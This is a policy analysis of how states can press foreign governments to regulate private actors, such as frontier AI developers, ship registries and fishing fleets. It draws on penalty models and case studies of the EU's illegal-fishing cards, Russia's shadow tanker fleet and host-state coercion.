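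A government that is reluctant to press its companies may also be right. Posner and Sykes argue that a penalty should equal the harm done to other states, adjusted for the chance of escaping it. If a state can trace only half of all violations, it should double the penalty. A larger penalty would lead governments to monitor wastefully and suppress useful activity. A $40 billion penalty with a 50 per cent chance of being imposed is therefore right for a crossing that does $20 billion of harm abroad. A rule that costs $5 billion a year and avoids an expected $1.2 billion of such harm would be a poor bargain for everyone. It would be worth its cost only if a crossing did more than about $83 billion of harm. Posner and Sykes observe that states rarely have any objective way to value the harm from a violation. People who fear that advanced AI could kill millions would put the harm from a crossing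 far higher, so much of what looks like unwillingness to act may be disagreement about the danger.

The punishing state could also pay part of the cost of enforcement. *Weak Sovereignty and Interstate War* models negotiations in which a government may be unable or unwilling to make its subjects comply with an agreement. A militarily weak government may accept terms that its subjects want to break, and peace can then require the foreign state to compensate that government for enforcing the terms or for the violations. In the Soviet withdrawal from East Germany, for example, Western governments doubted that the troops would obey an order to go home, and West Germany promised 12 billion marks to house them in the Soviet Union.

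In the low-will case, a payment of just over $3.8 billion a year would have the same effect as raising the penalty to more than $167 billion. The payment would have to be conditional on the government enforcing the rule. Payments also give governments a reason to exaggerate their reluctance, and voters in the paying country may not accept subsidizing a rival that is ahead of them in AI.

### Fines, licences and stop orders

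A fine imposed after a crossing is a weak incentive because the developer will probably never pay it. In the example, the precaution prevents a crossing in 6 years out of 100, and only 30 per cent of crossings lead to a fine. The precaution therefore saves the developer, on average, less than two cents a year for each dollar of the fine (0.06 × 0.3 = 0.018).

Raising the fine increases deterrence only up to what the company can pay. *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (2023), an economic analysis of collective punishment, includes the same limit for a person in its model. A developer with assets of $2 billion would have no more to fear from a $5.6 billion fine than from a $2 billion one. On the example's figures, even the threat of losing everything would justify spending only $36 million a year on precautions.

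A licence can avoid both problems. The government could make the precaution a condition of a licence for large training runs, and suspend the licence if inspectors find the precaution missing. If inspectors had a 50 per cent chance each year of noticing, and a suspension would cost the developer $400 million, skipping the precaution would have an expected cost of $200 million a year. The developer would then spend the $100 million on the precaution however likely it thought a crossing was.

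The same calculation would apply to a fine for the missing precaution, so much of the advantage of a suspension comes from acting before a company crosses the line. But a suspension can also hurt a company that cannot pay a fine, or one too rich to be affected by it. A stop order goes further because it ends the dangerous work, as long as the company obeys.

How a government can press its developers depends on whether it knows what to look for. Posner and Sykes describe a similar problem in employment. An employer who can easily check a precaution can require it and dismiss anyone who skips it. An employer who can't see whether staff are being careful can only threaten to punish them after an accident, which does little to deter people who have few assets and can easily find similar work. A developer that could move its training runs to another country is in a similar position.

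A government that can suspend an AI developer's licence may still be unwilling to do so. If it closed the country's leading AI laboratory, it would lose revenue, investment and perhaps a technological lead. *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* gives the revocation of a licence as an example of a sanction that costs nothing to impose, which may be true of a driving licence but is not true here. The developer knows what the government would lose and may expect ministers to back down. If it believes they would enforce only one suspension in three, the expected cost of skipping the precaution falls from $200 million to about $67 million, and it will skip it.

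### Why threaten the government at all

Medieval English villagers faced similar pressure. When someone was robbed in a village, its residents had to pursue the robber, and if they failed to identify him, they had to repay the victim's loss. *Collective Responsibility* (Miceli, 2013) discusses this rule among many older forms of group punishment. Such a rule can be useful when the authorities can't reach an offender but other members of his group can watch him, because those members may then restrain him or hand him over.

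The law professor Daryl Levinson argued in *Collective Sanctions* (2003) that a group may be a sensible target for a penalty even if most of its members have done nothing wrong, because some of them are better placed than any outsider to identify and control the wrongdoer. Penalizing the group gives those members a reason to do so. The Grameen Bank in Bangladesh applied the same idea to lending by making small groups of villagers responsible for each other's loans, because neighbours knew who was likely to repay and the bank did not.

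A foreign penalty on a whole country is only partly like the village rule, because a soybean farmer who loses an export market cannot watch an AI laboratory the way villagers could watch one another. Only the government can send inspectors, so the penalty has to work by persuading it to act. The farmers can lobby for that, but *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* cites an earlier finding that members of large, wealthy groups have less reason to help prevent wrongdoing, because each can leave the effort to others. A penalty concentrated on one organised industry may therefore produce more pressure than an equally costly one spread across the economy.

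Posner and Sykes set two conditions for holding a state liable for private acts that harm other states. The state must be able to monitor the people responsible at reasonable cost, and direct remedies against those people must be inadequate, for instance because they have too little money or are beyond the reach of the courts. Posner and Sykes treat state liability as a version of vicarious liability, the domestic rule that makes an employer pay for harm done by an employee at work. Under that rule, a homeowner is usually not liable when their plumber floods the neighbours, because plumbers often have money of their own and few homeowners know enough about plumbing to supervise one.

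Australia could put pressure on OpenAI directly after the Medicare breach, so it had less need to threaten Washington. Direct remedies would not be enough if crossing a red line did more damage than any company could pay for.

It is harder to judge whether a government can monitor a developer at reasonable cost. A government without technical staff may lack the expertise to supervise a frontier laboratory well, but it can demand records, hire experts and pass laws. It can also open its courts to foreign victims. Posner and Sykes think this should be the main duty international law places on a state whose private citizens harm foreigners, because providing courts costs a state less than watching everyone. In the model, lawsuits by foreign victims would raise the developer's expected loss from a crossing without requiring the government to know which precautions work.

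### Incapacity or incentives

The usefulness of threats also depends on why states break international agreements. In *On compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that states often fail to comply without meaning to defy the rules. Treaties may be ambiguous, governments may lack the means to carry them out, or social and economic conditions may change after they sign. In such cases, the best response is to clarify the rules, help struggling governments and settle disputes by discussion.

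A government that breaks a treaty may well have been unable to comply, particularly if the treaty regulates private conduct. It can limit its own missiles by giving orders to its armed forces, but to limit AI training runs it must pass a law, staff an agency and persuade or compel companies that may understand the technology far better than it does.

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states do comply with most treaties and rarely face punishment under them, but they thought this was mainly because most treaties ask little more of governments than they would have done anyway. When an agreement demands real sacrifices, a state gains more by breaking it, so the expected penalty has to be large enough to remove that gain. They argued that fear of retaliation helped hold some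 US–Soviet arms agreements together even though the texts set no formal penalties.

In the model, Chayes and Chayes are mostly concerned with a low Δp, and Downs and colleagues with a high C. If a government accepts the rule but can't enforce it, a larger penalty does more harm without adding much safety, and the foreign state would do better to lend it inspectors or testing tools. If the government could enforce the rule but finds doing so too burdensome, technical help won't change its mind. Companies could comply perfectly with a red line that forbids only what none of them wants to do, even with no threat behind it. Downs and colleagues would expect punishment to be necessary for an agreement such as a ceiling that stops a leading developer's next training run.

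Records of compliance can't easily settle the argument. Chayes and Chayes themselves held that nobody can verify the general level of compliance empirically, and treated the two views as competing starting assumptions. Individual treaties offer some evidence. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution was clearly worded, its parties did not dispute its meaning, and they had enough time to meet their obligations. Some still missed their targets, and those with more political capacity did not comply better. This counts against incapacity as the explanation for those failures. It is weaker evidence about AI, because most of the parties were European states with established environmental agencies, while even rich governments have only recently begun to hire people who can test a frontier model.

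The distinction blurs over several years because governments can buy capacity. In the example, a government whose rule achieves a reduction of one percentage point would gain another $1 billion a year (0.05 × $20 billion) by increasing the reduction to six points. If hiring enough inspectors cost less than that, the original $40 billion threat would already give it a reason to hire them. If a rich state still lacks capacity after several years, that is therefore partly a spending choice. But a government cannot train inspectors within a month of a threat, and a poor state may never be able to afford them.

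Threats may also discourage cooperation that states would have offered without them. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan cite some evidence from studies of private contracts that outside coercion can crowd out voluntary compliance, and explore whether the same could happen between states. AI safety is vulnerable to this because foreign governments depend heavily on what developers and home governments choose to tell them about accidents.

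### Punishing a government that tried

Critics of threats against governments can point out that it's useless to punish a government for something it could not have prevented. If no available rule would reduce the chance of a crossing, Δp is zero, so q × Δp × S is zero however large the penalty. A government that expects the penalty anyway has more reason to prepare for it, by finding other export markets or threatening retaliation, than to use political capital pressing its developers. It might even help them move faster, hoping that a technological lead will protect it.

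The objection is weaker when effort makes some difference. The government in the original example still saves $1.2 billion a year by adopting the rule, although it would face the penalty after any crossing that happened anyway. But many penalties would fall on governments that had done what anyone could reasonably ask. Suppose half of all governments have the rule and a 4 per cent yearly chance of a crossing, while the other half have no rule and a 10 per cent chance. On average, 4 of every 14 crossings would occur under governments that had adopted the rule.

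The punishing state could instead make the penalty depend on effort, as the legal standard of due diligence does. Posner and Sykes suggest this form of liability for employers in cases such as sexual harassment, with the employer liable only if it failed to set and enforce a policy against the conduct. If the punishing state never penalised a government that had adopted and enforced the rule, the rule would save that government the entire $2 billion a year it would otherwise expect to lose (0.10 × $20 billion). Even the low-capacity government, whose rule achieves only a one-point reduction, would then have ample reason to adopt it. But a government could escape the penalty with a rule that barely works, so the punishing state would gain much safety only if it also required investment in inspectors.

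This reply holds only if outsiders can tell who has made an effort. In *The Enforcement Problem in Coercive Bargaining*, Schultz (2010) studied disputes over policies that one state can secretly change on its own, such as support for rebels in a neighbouring country. He found that conflict can break out even when both sides would prefer a compromise, because neither can rely on the compromise being kept. Agreements to stop supporting rebels are unlikely to reduce violence without monitoring, concessions from the other side, or both. A government that announced strict AI licensing and quietly exempted its favourite developer would create the same problem.

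Schultz's model concerns a government's own policy. *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (2012), by Gerard Padró i Miquel and Pierre Yared, is closer to the AI case. In its model, a ruler relies on a local agent to prevent disturbances but can't observe how hard the agent tries. The ruler sometimes has to intervene after a disturbance, even though this harms both of them, because an agent who never suffered for failure would stop trying. If a government's effort can't be observed at all, it may be unavoidable that some governments are punished despite doing their best.

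When the punishing state has only partial information about a government's effort, a penalty based on that effort can work worse than one that ignores it. Suppose the punishing state wrongly excuses half of the careless governments whose developers cross the line, and wrongly blames a quarter of the careful ones. Adopting the rule would then save a government $800 million a year, compared with $1.2 billion if the punishing state ignored effort.

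The punishing state can reduce these errors by judging things it can check, such as whether the government has a licensing law, how many inspectors it employs, whether it has ever stopped a training run, and whether it lets foreign experts examine its records. But a government might avoid inspecting a laboratory because its own records could become evidence against it. Posner and Sykes acknowledge that an employer may avoid monitoring for the same reason.

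A lower penalty for governments that report crossings themselves would help. In the example, a government that discovers a crossing and stays silent has a 50% chance of escaping the $40 billion penalty, so it expects to lose $20 billion. If reporting made a penalty certain, the government would report only if the punishing state had promised to charge it less than $20 billion.

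## Pressure on flag states over ships and fishing fleets

For decades, states have pressed one another over the conduct of private ships and fishing boats, even though a ship's government usually hasn't ordered the harm, such as an oil spill on a foreign coast. They press the flag state, where the ship is registered and whose law governs it at sea. A flag state's position resembles that of a home government with AI developers, and the record shows how governments respond to real pressure.

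### What a flag state must do

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea sets out the flag state's duties. Article 91 lets each state decide which ships may fly its flag, but requires a "genuine link" between ship and state. The Convention doesn't define this link. In 1999, in a case about the tanker *Saiga*, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that other states cannot challenge a ship's registration on the ground that the link is missing.

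Article 94 requires the flag state to exercise effective control over its ships in administrative, technical and social matters. The state must keep a register of its ships, have them surveyed, and make sure their officers and crews are competent. Article 217, which covers pollution, requires the state to keep ships in port if they fall short of international standards, investigate violations wherever they happen, and set penalties severe enough to discourage them.

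The Convention gives other states few ways to pressure a negligent flag state. Under Article 94, a state with clear grounds to believe that a flag state has not exercised proper control over a ship may report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate and, if appropriate, act.

Many states run open registries, which accept ships whose owners have no other connection with the country. *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, a paper from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, gives the early example of American-owned ships in the 1920s, which could keep serving alcohol to passengers during Prohibition if they were registered in Panama. The three leading open registries, Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, now account for over 40 per cent of the world's shipping capacity.

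Some governments have a private company run their ship register, sometimes from another country. Companies based in Virginia run the registers of Liberia and the Marshall Islands, and a firm in the United Arab Emirates, Intershipping Services, has run Gabon's. The flag state stays legally responsible, but, according to RUSI, some of these operators have neither the mandate nor the capacity to check whether a ship is breaking sanctions. This adds another principal-agent relationship to the chain, because the government relies on a company whose business is attracting ships.

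A government that sells registration to foreign shipowners has little reason to police their ships. Suppose a small state has 500 foreign-owned ships on its register, each paying $10,000 a year. Strict inspections would cost the government $500,000 a year and drive 100 ships to a flag with looser rules, which would lose it another $1 million in annual fees. Any spills or accidents that the inspections prevented would have happened on other countries' coasts. The government would be $1.5 million a year worse off and would gain almost nothing.

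### Port inspections that rank flags

A ship has to enter port eventually, and there it comes under the port state's authority. European maritime authorities have coordinated their inspections since 1982 under the Paris Memorandum, and a similar Tokyo agreement covers the Asia-Pacific region. Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship until its owner repairs it. Both groups publish white, grey and black lists of flags, based on how often inspectors detain ships flying them.

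The Paris group's traditional method uses three years of inspections and treats a detention rate of 7 per cent as normal. For a flag with N inspections, the limit for the black list is

0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

The last term allows for chance, since a flag with few inspections could have several detentions through bad luck. The method subtracts the last two terms instead of adding them to find the limit for the white list. With 100 inspections, the limits are about 12 detentions for the black list and 2 for the white list. With 1,000 inspections, they are about 84 and 56, so the allowance for chance is proportionally smaller for a flag with more inspections.

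A poor ranking hurts every owner who uses the flag, because a ship's flag affects how often inspectors board it. Ports in the Paris group can also ban a ship that flies a badly ranked flag if it has been detained repeatedly. The owner of a well-run ship therefore loses time and money because of other owners' bad ships, and may move to a better-ranked flag. If a place on the black list drove away 200 of the 500 ships in the example, the small state would lose $2 million a year in fees, more than the $1.5 million that strict inspections would cost.

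The ranking gives a government a commercial reason to do its duty without anyone having to prove a breach of law. But it affects only ships that use the ports in question. RUSI points out that these inspection regimes cannot stop a registry from issuing flags, or stop a ship that has lost one flag from obtaining another. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has audited all its member states since 2016, but it cannot compel them to correct the problems the auditors find.

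### The 2015 opinion on fishing fleets

A fishing boat can harm a country without entering its ports. In 2013 a fisheries commission of seven West African states asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea what obligations a flag state has when its boats fish illegally in another country's waters. The tribunal answered in an advisory opinion on 2 April 2015.

The judges advised that the flag state must take the measures necessary to make its boats obey the coastal state's fishing laws. This duty of due diligence requires the flag state to have its boats properly marked, monitor what they do, and set penalties heavy enough to deter violations and take away the profit from them. If a coastal state reports illegal fishing, the flag state must investigate and report back on what it has done.

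The judges added that the frequency of illegal fishing does not determine whether a flag state has failed in this duty. Their opinion did not provide for inspectors or penalties, but the European Union already had both.

### From yellow card to import ban

The EU's rules on illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing took effect in 2010. They work through access to the EU market, which bought 34 per cent of the world's fish imports by value in 2018. Naiki and Rakpong (2022), in *EU–Third Country Dialogue on IUU Fishing*, explain that a shipment of fish needs a certificate, validated by the flag state, that the catch was legal. An exporter therefore depends on its government's validation, which is reliable only if the government knows what the boats under its flag are doing.

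The European Commission, the EU's executive, visits the exporting country, inspects its controls and exchanges comments with its government. If the Commission remains dissatisfied, it can issue a yellow card, a formal warning with public reasons and confidential recommendations. It considers how serious the illegal fishing is, whether the government enforces its rules effectively, and which international agreements the country has joined. A government that still fails to act gets a red card. The EU can then ban imports of fish caught by the country's vessels and keep European boats out of the country's waters. The Commission can lift either card if the government improves.

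The Commission judges a government's effort by things Commission officials can check, such as the wording of a law, the equipment in a monitoring centre or the inspections at a port. It also gives the government time to improve before the EU imposes a ban.

The threatened loss falls on the whole industry that has misbehaved, including its careful members. A tuna exporter might be able to prove through private records that its own fish was legal, but Naiki and Rakpong note that this would not protect the country from a card. Exporters who have done nothing wrong therefore have a reason to want their government to control the rest of the industry.

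The EU does not want to impose these bans, because it relies on imported seafood. The two legal scholars regard a red card as a failure for the EU too. Its threats have still been credible. By March 2022 the Commission had given yellow cards to 27 countries and red cards to six of them, according to *Driving Improvements in Fisheries Governance Globally* (2022), by the Environmental Justice Foundation, Oceana, The Nature Conservancy, The Pew Charitable Trusts and WWF.

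The EU has been less willing to confront powerful states. Kadfak, Barclay and Song point out in *Lessons from Thailand and Australia on the Diffusion of Anti-IUU Fishing Trade* that it has never carded China, despite arguable evidence of illegal fishing by Chinese fleets. They say the same of wealthy industrial countries in general, which goes too far, since South Korea and Taiwan both received yellow cards. But the exemption of China, the world's largest fishing nation, suggests that the method may be hard to apply to AI, where the leading developers are American and Chinese.

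### Thailand after the yellow card

European officials visited Thailand three times between 2011 and October 2014. They found that the government could not track Thai vessels abroad and that the main fisheries law, from 1947, allowed only weak penalties. After the third visit, Thai officials expected a yellow card and hurried to prepare a new act. The Commission issued the card on 21 April 2015, a week before the act appeared in the official gazette. Naiki and Rakpong judge that the act came too late and still left out many of Thailand's international obligations.

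The government then issued a Royal Ordinance, which the cabinet can do in an emergency before parliament debates it. The ordinance took effect in November 2015, and about 100 ministerial decrees and announcements followed. Every commercial vessel of 30 gross tonnage or more had to carry a satellite tracking device, and its owner had to submit logbooks. Inspectors began checking these vessels as they entered and left the 32 busiest ports. More than 80 full-time officers and 120 other staff followed the tracking signals at a new monitoring centre. For the worst offences, the owner could be fined 20 to 30 million baht (€500,000 to €750,000) or five times the value of the catch, whichever was higher.

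Between 2015 and July 2018, 4,448 cases led to fines totalling more than 400 million baht (about €10.5 million), or roughly €2,400 a case. That average is a tiny fraction of the maximum for serious offences and would not worry the owner of a large trawler. The tracking devices and port checks probably did more to change behaviour, because they applied on every trip, whether or not anyone had broken the law.

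The Environmental Justice Foundation and its partners report other signs of change. By July 2018 Thai authorities had identified and penalised 1,098 commercial-sized vessels fishing without licences. The commercial fleet shrank from 25,002 vessels in 2015 to 10,376 in 2020. The commission that manages tuna fishing in the Indian Ocean found Thailand compliant with 40 per cent of its requirements in 2013 and 92 per cent in 2020, based on the content of Thailand's submissions. The study also says that more than 4,000 officers now work on monitoring and enforcement, but that number comes from a sponsored article and deserves less trust.

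The Commission lifted the card in January 2019. Thailand had passed the pressure on to thousands of private boat owners in less than four years, and the EU had never imposed a ban.

Thailand's response looks surprisingly large for the trade at stake. In 2019 and 2020 the EU took only about 6 per cent of Thailand's fish exports by value, though the yellow card had partly caused the fall to that share. Kadfak and colleagues found in interviews that Thai officials and seafood companies feared for the reputation of Thai seafood in other markets as much as they feared a ban. Reports of forced labour on Thai boats had already damaged that reputation. European officials also discussed working conditions in their talks with Thailand, although the EU's fishing rules do not cover them.

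The type of government mattered too. The army had taken power in a 2014 coup, and its leaders wanted to improve their image at home and abroad. They could legislate by decree, and they left boat owners, processing companies, workers and campaign groups out of the talks with the EU. Naiki and Rakpong doubt that an elected government would have moved as fast. Thailand therefore shows what a foreign warning can achieve when the threatened government has a strong motive to act and unusual freedom to override its own industry.

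### How good the evidence is

Neither of the two main studies can show how much illegal fishing the EU's warning prevented. Naiki and Rakpong, both lawyers, followed Thailand's legislation through its dealings with the Commission. They can show that major reforms came after the warning and matched criticisms the Commission had already made. But the Commission's recommendations were confidential, so outsiders can't compare each one with what Thailand did, and Naiki and Rakpong had no second country to compare with Thailand.

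The 2022 study covers Belize, Guinea, Solomon Islands and Thailand. Its researchers reviewed documents and interviewed officials, fishing companies, academics and campaigners to assess changes in law, enforcement and the prevalence of illegal fishing. Five groups that campaign for stronger EU action on illegal fishing produced the study to highlight cases in which a card had led to improvement. They chose four countries whose cards the EU had already lifted, and did not compare them with countries that had failed to reform or had never received a card. They acknowledge that the EU's influence varied from one change to another and that other causes contributed.

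The study's evidence is strongest on legislation. All four governments had begun to change their laws within a year of the card, which strongly suggests that the cards had an effect. The evidence that illegal fishing fell is much weaker. The researchers found no full record of penalties in Thailand before and after the card, and none of Thailand's vessels had been on the international lists of illegal fishing boats before it. A smaller fleet may mean less illegal fishing, but it doesn't prove it.

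### After the card was lifted

Thai boat owners have been trying to loosen the rules ever since. Baird Maritime's *Thai commercial fishermen push for dedicated marine fisheries department*, an opinion piece sympathetic to them, describes their view that the 2015 ordinance was a "fundamental misstep" that nearly destroyed the industry. Members of parliament tried to amend the fisheries laws in early 2023, but parliament was dissolved before they finished. The fishermen then urged parties to promise reform at the next election.

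By late 2026 the Thai government was considering a rule that would let fishing boats transfer their catch to other boats at sea. Owners want the rule because it would save them the cost of sailing back to port. Transfers at sea would also make it harder to tell which boat had caught the fish, and easier to move workers between boats out of inspectors' sight. According to HeadTopics' *EU ประเมินประมงไทย 8-9 ธ.ค. ชี้ 2 ปมเสี่ยงสถานะใบเขียว*, a summary of a Thai newspaper report, EU officials were due to assess the country's controls on 8 and 9 December. The Environmental Justice Foundation had also given the EU drone evidence of suspected illegal fishing by boats below 30 gross tonnage, which do not have to carry trackers.

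Thailand still had a clean record with the EU at that point, and the prospect of a second yellow card gave its government a reason to resist the owners. Other countries have lapsed, and the Commission gave second yellow cards to Panama in December 2019 and Ghana in June 2021. Such a threat has to remain in place because the industry still has reasons to want weaker rules after the foreign inspectors leave.

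### Taiwan, Vietnam and the red cards

Other governments faced the same threat with different fleets and different means of controlling them.

| Country | Yellow card | Red card | Card lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belize | November 2012 | November 2013 | December 2014 |
| Guinea | November 2012 | November 2013 | October 2016 |
| Solomon Islands | December 2014 | None | February 2017 |
| Thailand | April 2015 | None | January 2019 |
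| Taiwan | October 2015 | None | June 2019 |
| Vietnam | October 2017 | None | Still in force in late 2026 |

Taiwan has a large fleet that fishes far from home. In 2016 its legislature passed a law on distant-water fishing with fines of up to NT$30 million, and the authorities tightened their tracking of vessels. Legislators also strengthened a separate law on Taiwanese citizens who invest in fishing boats under foreign flags. Otherwise, an owner could have avoided the new rules by registering a boat elsewhere and still running it from Taiwan.

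Vietnam has tried hard but has still not satisfied the Commission. *Efforts to lift the EU's yellow card* (Pham, 2025) describes a new fisheries law in 2017 and stricter rules and penalties in 2024. Tampering with a vessel's tracking device can now bring a fine of up to 1 billion dong (about $38,000) or up to seven years in prison. The coast guard, border guard and fisheries authorities must respond together when a vessel's signal disappears. Vietnam's seafood exports to the EU fell by more than 12 per cent after the yellow card, according to a 2021 newspaper report that Pham cites, although the pandemic may explain part of the fall.

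The main difficulty is the number of small boats. Vietnam requires trackers only on boats longer than 15 metres, and in many provinces smaller boats outnumber these by more than two to one. The law confines small boats to coastal waters, but fish stocks there have collapsed in many places, so boat owners have a reason to go further out, sometimes into other countries' waters. Pham also criticises the lack of a rule on how often trackers on larger boats must report their position.

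Vietnam's government has passed the pressure down to the officials who deal with individual boats. In August 2026, after the Commission's fifth inspection, a deputy prime minister signed a plan to get the card lifted by the end of the year. Under the plan, officials were to check tracking equipment whenever a boat entered or left port, and to refuse catch certificates for boats without valid records, according to VietnamPlus' *Action plan issued to address EC recommendations on combating IUU fishing*.

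Provincial governments then had to apply such measures to individual owners. Authorities in Dong Thap, a province in the Mekong Delta, imposed fines of nearly 4 billion dong (about $152,000) for 53 violations in the first half of 2026, according to Việt Nam News' *Đồng Tháp strengthens efforts to tackle illegal fishing*. The province is also paying some owners to leave the industry. VietnamPlus' *Dong Thap tightens fishing vessel management to combat IUU fishing* describes a programme of about 30 billion dong ($1.16 million), most of it for scrapping boats. By the province's own count, none of its boats has entered foreign waters illegally since 2024.

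On 13 October 2026 the deputy prime minister told officials that lifting the yellow card was still a particularly important political task, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam targets EC's IUU fishing 'yellow card' removal as top political priority* (2026). In early December the ministry again urged coastal provinces to correct the faults the Commission had found, according to Báo Ảnh Việt Nam's *Key Tasks to Fully Address IUU Fishing Violations* (2026). Vietnam has been under a yellow card for nine years, which suggests that it lacks capacity more than will, and cheap trackers for small boats might achieve more than a harsher threat. Thai officials, who had been through the same process, have given Vietnam technical advice.

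Capacity can grow quickly where the fleet is small. Solomon Islands more than doubled its number of fisheries officers in 2016, and officials and companies told the 2022 study's researchers that the yellow card was largely responsible. Guinea took longer. An aerial survey in 2001 found 60 per cent of the vessels in its waters committing offences. After its red card, the government ordered aerial patrols, satellite trackers and higher fines, but it still failed to supply data to international fisheries bodies, probably because it had no means of collecting it.

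Belize's government had to choose between income from its ship registry and income from exports. A private company ran the registry, reportedly with lax controls, and many of the boats had foreign owners. The prime minister said he was prepared to give up the registry if necessary to keep exporting. The government took over the registry in 2013 and passed a much stricter law on high-seas fishing. The Commission still gave Belize a red card that November, partly because the number of Belize-flagged vessels on international lists of illegal fishing boats had risen from six to eight since the warning. It lifted the card 13 months later.

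Many owners left, and Belize's high-seas fishing fleet fell from 96 vessels in 2013 to 21 in 2020, according to interviews in the 2022 study. Most of the fall came soon after the government took over. The Environmental Justice Foundation and its partners treat the smaller fleet as a sign of higher standards, which is a fair judgement of Belize. But the study does not trace where the boats went, and any that moved to a flag with looser rules could have gone on fishing as before.

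A red card also puts little pressure on a government with few fish exports. Naiki and Rakpong conclude that a card leads to reform when the country still has an interest in exporting. Comoros received a red card in 2017 and Cameroon in 2023, and neither had much fish trade with the EU to lose. Both have since offered their flags to oil tankers that other registries had removed.

### Tankers that changed flags

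After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the G7 tried to reduce Russia's oil income by capping the price of its oil. Western companies could insure and carry Russian oil only if it sold for less than the cap. Russia and its trading partners responded by assembling a "shadow fleet" of ageing tankers with hidden owners and little need for Western services. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?*, published in 2026, estimates that this fleet carries nearly 70 per cent of the crude oil Russia exports by sea. Iran and North Korea had been using similar fleets for years.

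A tanker needs a flag to sail lawfully, so the United States, the EU and Britain sanctioned individual ships and pressed flag states to remove them from their registers. Several governments did so. RUSI reported in 2025 that Panama had removed more than 650 vessels since 2019 and had announced that it would no longer register tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old. That count starts before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so it includes ships with no connection to Russian oil. RUSI also reported a positive response from Barbados.

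The tankers' owners found new flags, in some cases within days. When Liberia removed ships belonging to Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company, Gabon quickly registered them through the private firm in the Emirates. Britain and the EU put sanctions on that firm in July 2025. Other tankers moved to Cameroon, Comoros, Gambia, Sierra Leone and several more small registries. Gabon and Gambia later struck off some of the tankers they had taken in, and the owners had to look for new flags again.

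Registries could make it harder for removed ships to find a new flag by warning one another about them, but they are not obliged to. In 2025 only 13 registries belonged to the main agreement for sharing such information. A small state that sells flags also gains whenever another registry removes a ship, because the owner urgently needs a new flag and may pay well for it.

As the choice of flags narrowed, more tankers began to sail under false ones. A ship might fly the flag of a country that had never registered it, or carry forged papers. Windward, a company that sells shipping data, found false flags on nearly 40 per cent of tankers linked to Iran, including 33 vessels under sanctions for carrying Russian oil. In April 2025 Estonian officials detained the *Kiwala*, which flew the flag of Djibouti although Djibouti had no record of the ship.

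False flags are risky for the owner because a ship without a genuine registration is stateless. It loses the protection international law gives a properly registered ship in transit, so other states can board it more freely. Belgium, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany and Sweden have each boarded and detained at least one tanker from the shadow fleet. The pressure on flag states was therefore useful even when the tankers kept sailing, because it left them without a government that could object.

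Some owners then registered their ships in Russia itself. RUSI reports that Russian registrations of shadow-fleet tankers rose sharply in late 2025 and early 2026, after the United States and European countries boarded a series of ships. During one pursuit, the owner of the tanker *Bella 1* moved it to the Russian register and renamed it *Marinera*. American forces still boarded it, and the United States and Britain maintained that a ship could not change its flag while being chased. Boarding a ship that has openly flown the Russian flag for months would be far more dangerous, since Russia has already sent warships and a fighter jet to escort tankers.

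The rise slowed after January 2026. Some experts think Russia had mainly wanted to protect tankers trading with Venezuela from an American blockade. RUSI's researcher suggests the rise also slowed because Russia does not want the responsibilities of a flag state. If one of these old ships caused a major spill under the Russian flag, Russia would have to answer for failing to inspect and control it. Russia had also campaigned for a seat on the IMO's council in November 2025 and cares how other shipping nations see it. The duties in Articles 94 and 217 may therefore discourage Russia a little, even though no court is likely to enforce them.

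### Owners who could leave

The pressure changed what governments did in both industries. Thailand rewrote its laws within months, Belize gave up a profitable arrangement, and Panama removed hundreds of ships. Thai trawlers became easier to track and inspect, but the tankers kept carrying oil and earning Russia an estimated $85 billion a year. RUSI's researcher argues that the campaign has at least made the tanker fleet more expensive and difficult to run, since owners must pay for new flags and risk detention.

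The difference lies largely in how much each owner depended on the threatened state. A Thai boat owner depended on Thai ports, crews and canneries, and could not keep that business by registering the boat in Gabon. A tanker owner might have had no connection with Panama except an entry in its register. By deleting the entry, Panama did what foreign governments wanted but lost its authority over the ship. Removing a private party from its jurisdiction is the easiest way for a threatened government to comply, but it can leave that party under weaker supervision.

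To make its fishing fleet comply, a country needs boats that can't leave and a way to see what they are doing. Vietnam's small boats are no more able to leave than Thailand's, but the Vietnamese government still struggles to control them.

States can also make switching flags less attractive. Taiwan regulated its citizens' investments in foreign-flagged boats, so its rules still applied to owners who changed flags. Port rankings make bad flags costly to use. RUSI proposes a similar measure for tankers, an official British and EU list of high-risk registries. Banks and insurers could then refuse business with any ship on those registries, and a small state that sold flags to sanctioned tankers would lose its other customers. This would do little about tankers under the Russian flag, because the Russian government itself profits from the oil.

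## Pressure on host states over armed groups and criminal hackers

Fighters and hackers have to live somewhere, whereas a tanker's owner can change its flag in a few days. A foreign government that can't reach such a group often threatens the host state, meaning the state from whose territory the group operates. A threat over AI involves the same three parties: a state that fears harm, a government that it can punish, and a private group that this government does not command.

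Some hosts sponsor the group with money, weapons or training. Others tolerate it because it does little harm at home and confronting it would do more. Still others want to be rid of the group but lack the police or soldiers to do it. A threat gives a sponsor or a tolerant host a reason to change its policy, but a weak host would still lack the forces to act. Governments also move between these positions. The political scientists Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili write in the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to their book on the subject that Arab governments' relations with armed groups ranged from patronage to hostility. These relations usually depended more on a government's concern for its own survival than on its declared support for the group's cause.

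### Israel's pressure on its neighbours

Pearlman and Atzili's *Triadic Coercion* (2018) examines 70 years of Israeli threats and strikes against neighbouring states over attacks from their territory. Triadic coercion is the use of military threats or punishment against a host state to make it stop an armed group on its territory. Although a state normally prefers its opponent to be weak, Pearlman and Atzili argue that triadic coercion works only against a host with at least a minimum of strength, because the host has to stop the group itself.

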